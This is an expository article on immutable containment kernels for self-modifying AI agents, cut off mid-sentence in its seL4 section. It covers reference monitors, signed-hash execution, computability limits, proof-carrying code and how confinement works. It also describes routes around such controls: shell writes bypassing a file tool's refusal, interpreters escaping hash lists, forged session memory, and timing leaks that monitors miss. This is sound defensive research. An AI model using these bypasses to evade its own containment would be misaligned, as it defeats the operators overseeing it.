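# Immutable containment kernels for self-modifying AI systems

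## What a containment kernel is

A containment kernel is a small, fixed piece of trusted software that controls which programs an AI system may run and what effects those programs may have outside the system. The system may change any part of itself except the kernel. The idea mostly concerns AI agents. An agent is a language model joined to a harness, the program that turns the model's output into actions (running a command, writing a file, calling a web service) and returns the results to the model. Because much of an agent is code and agents can write code, an agent with access to its own files can rewrite parts of itself, which is called self-modification.

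The phrase "immutable containment kernel" appears in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that proposed four safeguards for self-modifying AI. The first is the kernel, a control layer that no AI process can rewrite. All input and output, all system calls (requests that a program makes to the operating system) and all updates to the model must pass through it. The other three safeguards are a signed human approval for every change, two independent validators for high-risk decisions, and public audit logs. The kernel's code and logs are also meant to be tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect an alteration afterwards. Containment still depends on the kernel being impossible to rewrite, because a kernel that the system had already rewritten could let a harmful action through before anyone checked for tampering. The post does not specify where the kernel sits, what rules it applies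 or how anyone would establish that it works.

"Immutable" here means that the contained system cannot replace the containment kernel. Operators still can, by reinstalling it or changing the hardware.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a worked-out version of this idea since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that the Air Force had asked for a research plan. The panel assumed a malicious user who already has legitimate access to the machine and can program it. Such a user resembles a self-modifying agent much more closely than an outside intruder does. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop this user, so the panel placed the defence in the part of the system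 that controls how programs execute.

The panel's central concept is the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of authorised references. One can picture the list as a matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), each column is an object (a file, a device or another program), and each cell holds the subject's rights over the object, such as READ, WRITE or EXECUTE. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study, Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), described the mechanism that implements this concept as "a device to provide containment of programs in execution".

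Anderson required the mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Each of these properties is close to useless without the other two. Programs can bypass a tamperproof check if some accesses don't go through it. If every access does go through the check but a program can edit the check or the list it uses, the program can grant itself any access it likes. A mechanism that is merely small can be fully understood, but a hostile program can still alter or bypass it. A large mechanism might be tamperproof and cover every access, but nobody could establish either fact, so nobody would have grounds to rely on it. Anderson's second volume equated "small enough" with being capable of a proof of correctness, a standard that the seL4 operating-system kernel project pursued decades later.

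The panel applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself was counted as the mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis. The system also failed the requirement to resist tampering, since several test teams had already broken in.

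Anderson gave such break-in tests little weight as evidence of safety. They can reveal flaws, but a failed attack does not show that a system is secure. No team known to the panel had failed to break in. The third requirement is needed in practice because testing from outside cannot replace understanding the mechanism.

Anderson also says that if the mechanism has to skip its check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamperproof and small. For example, if a containment kernel exempts the agent's update script, that script becomes part of the kernel.

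Current coding agents do badly by this standard. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked deployed agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. It judged 11 equivalent and 65 missing, and most of the missing ones were protections. It also judged that rules written into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, met none of Anderson's three requirements. That seems right, because a prompt is one input among many to a model that cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and nothing forces the output to comply with it. The paper also tested three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks were in individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the shell, the general command interpreter.

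The remedy is to put the check below the tools. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the host computer's input and output layer, because a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls observes only the actions that the agent declares. Even at the lower level, a monitor is "always invoked" only for a particular set of channels. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a monitor that can use the operating system to block a tool process from every network destination except the monitor's own gate. The paper states explicitly that this does not cover writes to a shared folder that another process acts on, messages between local processes, or shared memory. Most claims of complete coverage would be more useful if they also listed the channels they exclude.

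*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that the reference monitor concept determines where enforcement must happen, but not which approvals or evidence an action should require. Those rules are the policy, and even a flawless kernel will enforce a bad policy.

### The trusted computing base, and how to keep it small

Even a correct kernel can't enforce its restriction if the processor's memory protection fails. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software in which a fault could let a program past the restriction. The kernel is often a small part of the TCB, so the kernel's size alone can understate how much has to work correctly.

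*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collects eight design principles for protection mechanisms, offered as warnings more than absolute rules. Most of the argument for containment kernels depends on three of these principles.

Complete mediation means that the mechanism checks whether every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers easily forget. Any shortcut that reuses the stored result of an earlier check is suspect, because the permission may have changed since then.

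Least privilege means that every program runs with only the rights its job needs. This limits the damage from an error. It also shortens audits, because few programs could have misused any given right.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that flaws opening unwanted paths do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. People have to find such flaws by inspecting the code line by line, which they can only do if the design is small.

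Complete mediation and economy of mechanism are in tension because each channel the kernel must check (files, network, processes, the loading of model weights) adds code to it. The usual solution is to remove channels instead of checking them. For example, if the agent's environment has no network interface, the kernel needs no rules about networks.

Capabilities serve the same purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object named in it. The alternative is an access control list, which belongs to the object and names everyone who may use it. In terms of Anderson's matrix, an access control list stores a column and a set of capabilities stores a row. A kernel that uses lists has to establish who is making each request, whereas holding a capability is proof enough. A program that holds only a capability to append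 to one log file cannot even name a second file. However, if holders can pass copies on, an operator who wants to withdraw access has to find or disable every copy.

### What a kernel can see of a system that changes itself

The contained system has to include everything that runs on the agent's behalf, because otherwise the agent could leave containment by launching a helper process. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines the contained system as the model, the code that drives it and every process that either of them starts.

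A containment kernel acts on requests to start programs and on boundary events, which are effects that cross from the contained system to the outside. It cannot detect a modification that produces neither, so the visibility of a change depends greatly on which part of itself the system edits.

| Editable part | How a change reaches the kernel | What the kernel can enforce | What it cannot determine |
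|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | A file write, then a program start | Refuse the write, or refuse to start the new version | What a running process changes in its own working memory |
| Tools | A new file, then a program start | Refuse the start, or limit the rights of the tool | In general, what the tool will do on every input |
| Prompts | A write to a text file, or no event at all | Make the file read-only | How the model will respond to the text |
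| Memory (saved notes, session records) | A write now and a read in a later session | Restrict who writes, and keep old versions | Whether a note is true, or will later act as an instruction |
| Weights | A write of a very large file of numbers, then a load | Refuse to load a file without approval | What behaviour the numbers will produce |

Changes to harness code and tools are relatively easy to contain, because they have no effect until something runs the new code, and the kernel controls what runs. Judging an unfamiliar program is still much harder than comparing a program with an approved copy, because no procedure can decide in general what an arbitrary program will do.

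Prompts and memory are harder to secure because they are data that steer behaviour. Li and colleagues tested three agents, and all three loaded a forged session record as though the user had written it. The researchers did not class this as an exploit, since the forger needs write access to the user's files. But a self-modifying agent normally has that access to its own records. A kernel can remove it by making old records read-only or keeping them outside the agent's workspace, but it cannot determine whether a note it permits will mislead a later session.

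A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine how it responds to input. The forum proposal requires model updates to pass through the kernel, which is feasible when the weights are stored in a file that only the kernel can load. The requirement cannot be enforced in two common arrangements. If the model runs on a provider's servers, a kernel on the agent's machine handles only requests to those servers, and the provider can replace the weights without causing any event on that machine. If the kernel has let a training process hold the weights in writable memory, each update is ordinary arithmetic inside that process and does not pass through the kernel. To control weight changes, a kernel must therefore run on the machine that holds the weights and keep the working copy read-only.

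Even when the kernel has the weights file, it can only identify the weights, not read a plan or an intention from them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) builds this limit into its definition of the monitor, which is a function of intercepted effects and needs no access to the agent's internal state. The advantage is that the paper's proof that the monitor enforces its rules assumes nothing about how the language model behaves, only that the monitor intercepts every effect and describes it correctly. The disadvantage is that identical requests get identical answers, whatever their purpose. If the policy allows an agent to send e-mail to customers, the kernel will allow both helpful and fraudulent messages unless a rule about their content distinguishes them.

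### A worked example: running only what an operator has signed

Suppose a kernel's single rule about execution is that it starts a program only if the program's hash is on a list the operator has signed. A hash is a short number, commonly 256 bits, that a fixed procedure computes from the bytes of a file. Changing any byte changes the hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash. The operator signs the list with a private key. The kernel holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one.

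Write $h(p)$ for the hash of program $p$, $L$ for the list, $n$ for its version number, $s$ for the signature and $K$ for the public key. Let $n_0$ be the highest version number that the kernel has accepted so far. Then the rule is:

$$\text{run}(p) \iff \text{Verify}(K, (n, L), s) \;\wedge\; n \ge n_0 \;\wedge\; h(p) \in L$$

The list has a version number so that the operator can withdraw approval of a program. Without the number, the agent could keep an old list and present it after the operator had removed a program, because the old list's signature would still be valid.

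Now suppose that the agent needs charts and writes itself a tool, `chart`, that turns a table of figures into an image.

1. The agent writes the file to its workspace. This is a boundary event, and the policy permits it. The tool is inert so far.
2. The harness requests that `chart` be started. The request goes to the kernel, because no other component can start a program.
3. The kernel copies the file into memory that the agent cannot write, and computes the hash of the copy. The copy matters. If the kernel hashed the file in the workspace and then ran it from there, the agent could swap the contents between the check and the run.
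4. The kernel verifies the signature and the version of the list, looks for the hash and does not find it. It refuses. It would also refuse if the list were missing or unreadable, which is what fail-closed means.
5. The kernel returns an error to the harness and logs the hash. The error is more than a courtesy. *Kairos* notes that a monitor must report a refusal, so that the agent does not carry on as if the effect had taken place.
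6. The harness puts the file in a queue for approval. The operator reads the code on a separate machine and computes the hash there, from the bytes actually read. Accepting a hash that the agent supplied would allow the agent to show one program and register another.
7. The operator adds the hash to the list, raises the version number and signs. Anyone may deliver the new list to the kernel, the agent included, because its validity rests on the signature and not on the messenger.
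8. The harness makes the request again. The kernel repeats the whole check, finds the hash and starts its own copy of `chart`, with a capability to read one input folder and another to write one output folder, and no network.

If the agent changes even one character of `chart`, the hash changes and the cycle starts over. This would make the rule impractical for an agent that rewrites its tools hundreds of times a day. The rule also has a well-known weakness. If the list includes an interpreter, which runs programs supplied to it as text, the interpreter's hash doesn't cover any of the scripts the agent gives it.

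*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies a similar scheme to cloud infrastructure. Agents hold no standing credentials. The cloud's interfaces accept changes only with the broker's credentials, and the broker makes a change only with an admission certificate.

The approved run of `chart` depended on all of the following:

- the processor and its memory protection, including control over devices that can write to memory directly;
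- the firmware and the start-up code that loaded the genuine kernel with the genuine public key;
- the kernel's code, and the compiler that translated it (Anderson already asked for compilers free of hidden entrances, or for an independent check of their output);
- the storage that holds the public key and the last version number;
- the hash function and the signature scheme, both as mathematics and as the kernel implements them;
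- the private key and the machine on which the operator signs, since whoever obtains the key can approve anything;
- every program already on the list, to the extent of the rights it runs with;
- the absence of another way in, such as an administrator account or physical access to the machine;
- the operator's reading of the code.

Several of these lie outside the reference monitor concept. Anderson excluded user identification, physical security, secure communications and correctly working hardware, and treated them as conditions that others must supply. The model, the harness and the agent's description of the tool are not on the list, so the agent could have lied about `chart` without getting an unsigned program to run. It could still have written a harmful program that looked harmless to the operator, and the kernel would have run it as signed.

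## What a kernel can decide about code before it runs

In the signing example, the kernel only compared hashes, and a person judged whether `chart` was harmless. That person is slow and can be fooled, so it would be better if the kernel could analyze programs itself and reject the harmful ones. But no kernel can classify every program correctly. This limit comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of which questions a procedure can answer, and it is narrower than people often think.

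### The halting-problem argument

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always stops and gives the right answer. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that the halting problem, the question of whether a given program $T$ eventually stops when it runs on a given input $I$, is undecidable. Suppose a procedure answered this question correctly for every program and input. Then one could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program, so no such procedure can exist.

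Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, carried this result over to harm. They write $R$ for an AI's program and $D$ for its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. A function $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ is supposed to return TRUE if running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control, blocks the run in the first case and allows it in the second. The argument shows that Harm cannot exist:

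1. Assume that Harm always stops and is correct for every $R$ and $D$.
2. Pick any program $T$ and any input $I$. Build a new program, HaltHarm, with two lines. The first line runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation. The second calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time.
3. The first line cannot hurt anyone, because $T$ only calculates and has no access to the outside. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when it reaches its second line.
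4. It reaches the second line exactly when $T$ stops on $I$.
5. Therefore

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{TRUE} \iff T \text{ stops on } I$$

6. Anyone who had Harm could now solve the halting problem for every $T$ and $I$, which is impossible. The assumption in step 1 is false.

The argument does not require anyone to run HaltHarm. Suppose that $T$ goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. HaltHarm is then harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. To decide whether this dozen-line program is safe, the kernel would have to settle a question in number theory that dates from 1742.

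Rice's theorem of 1953, which Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke, extends the result beyond harm to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its hash, which a kernel can check.

A kernel can err by running a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one. The theorem implies that every kernel makes some errors, but not which kind. A kernel that refuses everything never runs a harmful program. The signed list comes close to this, since it refuses every program nobody has approved.

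The paper's title suggests more than its theorem shows because the paper calls a machine "containable" only if the control strategy also lets it act whenever there is no reason to predict harm. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that judgments of whether a machine is harmful will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. A containment kernel can be designed to err only by refusing harmless code, which makes the system less useful but lets nothing harmful through. The title of the Max Planck Society's press statement on the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem.

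*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, makes a different objection, that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs while engineers work with particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that a superintelligence written in a general-purpose language, with the world as its input, falls outside those classes.

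CSER's point holds for programs written to be easy to analyse. A self-modifying agent writes its own new code, and may not write it that way. Even small programs can be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Turing machines (a simple abstract model of a computer) with only five internal states. When they wrote, about 40 of these behaved so irregularly that nobody had proved whether they ever stop. An online collaboration has since settled the five-state case, which supports CSER's claim that particular programs can be analysed, but the problem took decades to solve, which is too long for a kernel deciding whether to run new code. The kernel can refuse any code it cannot analyse, so the remaining problem is keeping refusals rare enough for the agent to stay useful.

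### Stopping a program while it runs

It is hard to judge in advance whether HaltHarm will cause harm, but a kernel can easily stop it while it runs, without determining whether $T$ will stop. If $T$ runs forever, no harm follows. If $T$ stops, the kernel blocks the call to HarmHumans. This works only if the kernel can recognise the forbidden step when it comes.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what this kind of enforcement can achieve. It covers every mechanism that monitors a program's steps and terminates the program when it is about to break the policy, including reference monitors and firewalls. Such a mechanism has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done with different inputs.

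Three conditions follow. In them, $\sigma$ is an execution (a finite or infinite sequence of steps), $\sigma[..i]$ is its first $i$ steps, and $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ means that the policy accepts $\sigma$.

- The policy must judge each execution by itself, without comparing it with other possible executions.
- If the policy rejects a finite execution $\tau$, it must reject every continuation of it: $\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma\; \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$. The program might end right after $\tau$, so the monitor cannot wait for a later step to put things right.
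- If the policy rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps: $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\; \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, a technical term that predates AI safety. A safety property requires that some identifiable bad thing never happens, so every violation begins at a specific moment and nothing later can undo it.

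Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. The first file read moves it to "file read", where it allows everything except sending. If the program tries to send in that state, the monitor terminates the program. This is a reasonable rule for an agent with access to both private documents and the network.

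Monitors cannot enforce the policy that the rule is probably meant to serve, which is that no secret should influence what outsiders can observe. Suppose a program sends the same e-mail every morning, at 9:00 if a secret bit is 0 and at 9:01 if it is 1. No single execution shows the leak, because the leak is the difference between what the program did and what it would have done with the other bit. The monitor sees only what the program did. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to stop information flow in fact enforce a stricter policy that rules out such flow. The ban on sending after reading is one such policy, and it also blocks many messages that contain no secret.

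A monitor also cannot guarantee that something good will happen. It can prevent a shop's program from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it cannot make the program deliver, because at every moment the program might still do so later. It cannot enforce every safety property either. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for this resource" is a safety property, but terminating a program does not stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account for such cases by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

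Terminating a program early never violates a safety property. Monitors are therefore easy to combine, because two running together enforce both policies. A monitor that permits nothing also satisfies every safety property, but this is the same trivial solution as refusing every program before it runs.

The two-state monitor still depends on complete mediation. Schneider warns that its definition of "send" must cover every way the program can send a message, including any buried deep in the system.

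### When permissions themselves can change

The rules so far have been fixed, but they change when an agent builds its own tools. When the kernel starts `chart` with the right to read one folder, it adds a row to Anderson's matrix of subjects and objects. If tools can create further tools and pass rights to them, the matrix keeps changing while the agent works. An operator wants to know in advance whether any sequence of permitted changes could produce a tool that can open a network connection.

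Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made this question precise. In their model, the matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then performs primitive operations that enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command for sharing a file may check that `own` is in the cell (owner, file) and then enter `read` into the cell (friend, file). A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it. The system is safe for that right if no sequence of commands from the starting matrix leads to a leak. Many leaks are intended, such as sharing a file, so the analyst first removes the trusted subjects from the matrix and then asks what the remaining ones could do.

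No procedure can decide, for every system, whether a right can leak. Harrison and colleagues proved this by building a matrix that behaves like a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. If a cell holds the symbol $X$, its subject has a right called $X$ over itself. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right named after the machine's current state. Each move becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the machine moves past the end of its tape, a command creates a new subject. The right named after the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine ever does.

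The commands in this construction have no loops and only check whether rights are present, but used repeatedly, they still amount to a general-purpose computer. An obvious simplification of the rules may not help. Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* state that the question remains undecidable in the monotonic case, where commands can add rights but never remove anything.

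Limiting each command to one primitive operation does make safety decidable. No command can then both create an object and attach a right to it, so newly created objects are nearly useless for building anything. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the original analysis of how hard this case is. The analysis ignored deletions, but under the original definition a system can leak a right by deleting it and entering it again. They repaired the proof, and the result still holds. It has little practical use, however, because such a system cannot create a file and make its creator the owner in one step.

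Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, since only finitely many matrices are then possible. Real computers are finite too, so strictly speaking the question is decidable for them as well. However, Harrison and colleagues showed that the version without creation is complete for polynomial space, which means that all known general methods for deciding it can still take exponential time.

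The most useful result came from designing the rules so that safety could be decided. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, recounts that in 1976 Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size.

Tripunitara and Li give a small example of how good rules make it easy to decide whether anyone can acquire a right. Alice owns a file, and nobody has the right `read`. The only command that can enter `read` anywhere requires the person granting it to hold `read` already, so nobody can ever acquire it, however many users and files the commands create. This follows from the rule alone, so no search is needed. A kernel can use the same idea for tools. If an agent can give a new tool only rights that the agent already holds, and no other rule adds rights, then creating more tools can never give the whole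 collection a right that none of its members had.

### Making the author supply the proof

Refusing everything the kernel cannot analyse is safe, but a small kernel cannot analyse much. Proof-carrying code leaves the analysis to the program's author. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a host computer that receives a program from an untrusted source, together with a proof that the program follows the host's safety policy. The host checks the proof quickly, without cryptography or consulting anyone else, and the result does not depend on who wrote the program or why.

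Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the method to code that outsiders add to an operating-system kernel. With an agent as the author, the steps are these:

1. The kernel publishes its policy as formal rules, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it.
2. The agent writes and compiles a program, and constructs a proof that the compiled code follows the rules.
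3. The agent submits the code and the proof together.
4. The kernel goes through the code and derives a formula from it, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code follows the rules.
5. The kernel checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula. If any step of the proof is invalid, it refuses the program.
6. The kernel runs the code at full speed, with no further checks for this policy.

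Suppose that `chart` reads entry $i$ of a table with $n$ entries, numbered from 0. The policy requires $0 \le i < n$ at every read. If the code tests $i$ first and reads only when the test succeeds, the verification condition is

$$\forall i, n:\; (0 \le i \wedge i < n) \Rightarrow (0 \le i \wedge i < n)$$

which is trivially true. If the agent deletes the test, the left-hand side disappears and the condition becomes $\forall i, n:\; 0 \le i \wedge i < n$. This is false, so no valid proof of it exists. Attaching the proof from the earlier version achieves nothing, because the kernel derives the formula from the code it is about to run.

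The method is consistent with the halting theorem because the kernel only checks proofs and does not have to find them. Finding a proof can take unlimited effort, but checking one always ends, because the proof is finite and the kernel can mechanically verify each step. To get the Goldbach version of HaltHarm accepted, an agent would first have to prove Goldbach's conjecture. Some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless, and the kernel refuses those too.

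A proof also covers every possible execution of a program, whereas a monitor checks only the one in progress. Schneider therefore excludes theorem provers from the class of mechanisms that his result limits. A proof could in principle show that a program's messages never depend on a secret, a property no monitor can enforce exactly. He also notes that for certain policies a compiler can produce the proof automatically, if the programmer uses a language whose type rules exclude the forbidden behaviour.

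The tradeoff is a different trusted computing base, which now includes the proof checker, the code that derives the formula, the formal policy, and a description of what each processor instruction does. If that description is wrong, the kernel accepts proofs that are valid for the described processor but may not hold for the real one.

### Proof as a foundation for AI safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to build the control of advanced AI on this kind of checking. Under their proposal an AI may write both the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". Their main argument is that intelligence does not help against a correct checker. However capable a system is, it cannot prove a false statement. Checking is also cheap. A verifier for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python and can check proofs in nearly all of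 mainstream mathematics, in time proportional to their length. (The Python interpreter and the operating system underneath it are much larger, and they also belong to the trusted computing base.)

A proof checker can stay the same size while the programs it admits become more elaborate. This makes it attractive for a containment kernel, because most safeguards need to improve as the contained system becomes more capable and finds more ways around them.

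Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal extends well beyond one kernel. They expect most deployed AI systems not to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. People would use neural networks to discover algorithms, and other AI tools would turn those algorithms into ordinary code with proofs. Hardware would run only code that comes with a proof. Similar checks would apply to drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories, and formal rules would control changes to the rules. In 2023 they conceded that automated verification was not yet powerful enough for this, but they expected it to be soon.

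Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. Gödel's completeness theorem establishes that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. The first inference is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down, and a violation, if one exists, may be just as hard for an attacker to find. The lack of a known proof therefore does not show that an attack is feasible.

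The more serious objections concern the physical world. A proof applies to a mathematical description, so a proof about a drone covers only someone's model of the drone. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal tools on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered design errors in that computer for every legal input, but it didn't cover defective transistors or the landing itself.

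Nobody has a model of the threats that Tegmark and Omohundro most want to exclude. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful requires a formal account of which sequences harm people. For a new virus, that could mean simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress. It supports using AI to develop verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

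Even a perfect model would need data about the actual state of the world, which can be very large. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. A buyer who receives a proof for a synthesis machine also cannot easily confirm that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring.

Defenders of the proposal reply that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are feasible to verify. They add that physicists already have a complete formal theory of the matter and forces in everyday life, and that engineering disciplines have their own tested models. The first argument is good, but the second is weak, because knowing the laws that govern every atom in a cell does not make it practical to compute the cell's behaviour.

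Proof-carrying code can now support a containment kernel's policies about events inside a computer, but nobody has shown how it could support policies about people and biology. "This program never opens a network connection" is a policy of the first kind. Engineers can write an accurate model of the events it concerns, and the kernel reads the very bytes it is about to run, so there is no doubt about which program the proof describes. "This program never helps anyone make a pathogen" is a policy of the second kind, and the objections apply to it in full.

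### The interpreter problem

All of these methods assume that the kernel knows what the program is. The assumption fails for interpreters such as Python and the shell, whose scripts escaped the hash check in the signing example. If $U$ is an interpreter, $p$ a script and $x$ the script's input, then

$$U(p, x) = p(x)$$

If the language of $U$ is general enough, every program has an equivalent script that $U$ can run. A signed list with $U$ as its only entry therefore lets the agent run the equivalent of any program without further approval.

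In their impossibility argument, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, the mathematical form of an interpreter for all programs. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. That is feasible for a system that translates documents or plays chess, but hardly for a coding agent, whose job is to run code it has just written.

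An operator could try to keep interpreters off the list, but many programs contain one. Spreadsheets run macros, web browsers run scripts, and build tools run commands from configuration files. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for finding every interpreter, because the ability to run any program supplied as input is a property of behaviour. A harness connected to a language model also resembles an interpreter, though an unreliable one. The text it reads can lead it to take new sequences of actions even if its code stays as the operator approved it.

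One remedy is to modify the interpreter so that it submits each script to the kernel before running it. The interpreter then becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a version that skipped this step would defeat the rule. Common interpreters are far too large to meet Anderson's standard. An approved script can also act as an interpreter itself by reading instructions from a data file that the kernel hasn't checked. Schneider describes a related arrangement in which the monitor sits inside a virtual machine, such as Java's, and checks a program's operations as they happen. This handles unfamiliar scripts better, but the virtual machine still has to be trustworthy.

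Another remedy is to weaken the language. If a scripting language has no operation for opening a network connection, no script in it can open one, provided the interpreter is correct. When the kernel approves the interpreter, it therefore approves only what the language can express. The drawback is that the agent loses any useful programs the language can't express.

The most common remedy leaves the language unchanged and restricts the process in which the interpreter runs. The kernel grants that process only the rights that would be acceptable if the interpreter received the worst possible script. If Python runs with one folder to read, another to write and no network, a hostile script can reach nothing more than a benign one can. The kernel doesn't need to determine whether the script is hostile. It only has to block steps outside those rights, which a monitor can do because staying within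 them is a safety property. A hostile script can still leave a harmful program in the folder it may write to, and the restriction doesn't protect a person who later runs that program somewhere else.

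## seL4 and the cost of proving a kernel correct

Confining an interpreter to a few harmless rights works only if the operating-system kernel that enforces those rights has no exploitable bug. A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, exempt from the memory protection that restrains other programs, so one mistake anywhere in its code can undo the confinement. In 2009 a group at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of their kernel, seL4, behaves as its specification describes. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues wrote that they believed this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The group also recorded how much work the proof took, which makes seL4 the best evidence of the effort needed to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small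 enough to analyse completely.

### What the kernel contains

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps only the functions that ordinary programs could not safely perform for themselves. It manages threads (sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor), address spaces (the memory each program can use), messages between programs, interrupts from devices, and capabilities. That takes 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. There are six system calls. Five of them require a capability from the caller, and the sixth just gives up the processor.

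File systems, network software and all device drivers except the timer driver run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. A disk driver, for example, holds capabilities to its disk's registers and to some memory. If the disk cannot write to memory directly, a bug in the driver can damage only what those capabilities let it access.

seL4 leaves even memory allocation to programs outside the kernel. Free memory starts out as "untyped" regions, each with a capability. A program that holds such a capability can ask the kernel to turn part of the region into a thread, a page table or another object. The kernel checks that the new object lies inside the region and overlaps nothing else, but it does not check whether the program should have it. Klein and colleagues concede that the program that hands out memory still belongs to the trusted computing base. However, people can verify that program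 separately, relying on what they have already proved about the kernel.

This division slows programs at run time, because they must cross into the kernel and back for services that a larger kernel would handle internally. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) measured 379 processor cycles for one access to a kernel object in seL4 on a Raspberry Pi. Switching in and out of privileged mode took 139 of them, and decoding the capability and checking its rights took 66. The paper's own design avoids the switch by using Rust's type rules to keep programs apart, and its basic operations ran 1.9 times as fast as seL4's on average. But the Rust compiler and libraries then have to be correct too. For an AI agent, the extra speed is a poor reason to rely on them, because 379 cycles take well under a microsecond and the agent spends seconds waiting for its language model.

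### From the specification to the machine code

A refinement proof shows that a simpler model allows every behaviour of a more detailed program. Klein and colleagues wrote three descriptions of seL4 and proved that each refines the one before it:

- The abstract specification, 4,900 lines in the language of the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, describes what each system call does but not how.
- The executable specification, 13,000 lines, fixes the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
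- The C code is the kernel that people actually run.

The scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, shows the difference. In the abstract specification, it may pick any ready thread or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority down and takes the first ready thread it finds. The C code does this with arrays and pointers. The abstract specification permits any thread the C code picks, so the refinement holds even though the abstract specification doesn't mention priorities.

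To prove this for a whole kernel, one defines a relation $R$ between abstract states $\sigma$ and detailed states $s$ that holds when both describe the same situation. Then one shows, for every possible step of the detailed program, that the abstract model has a matching step:

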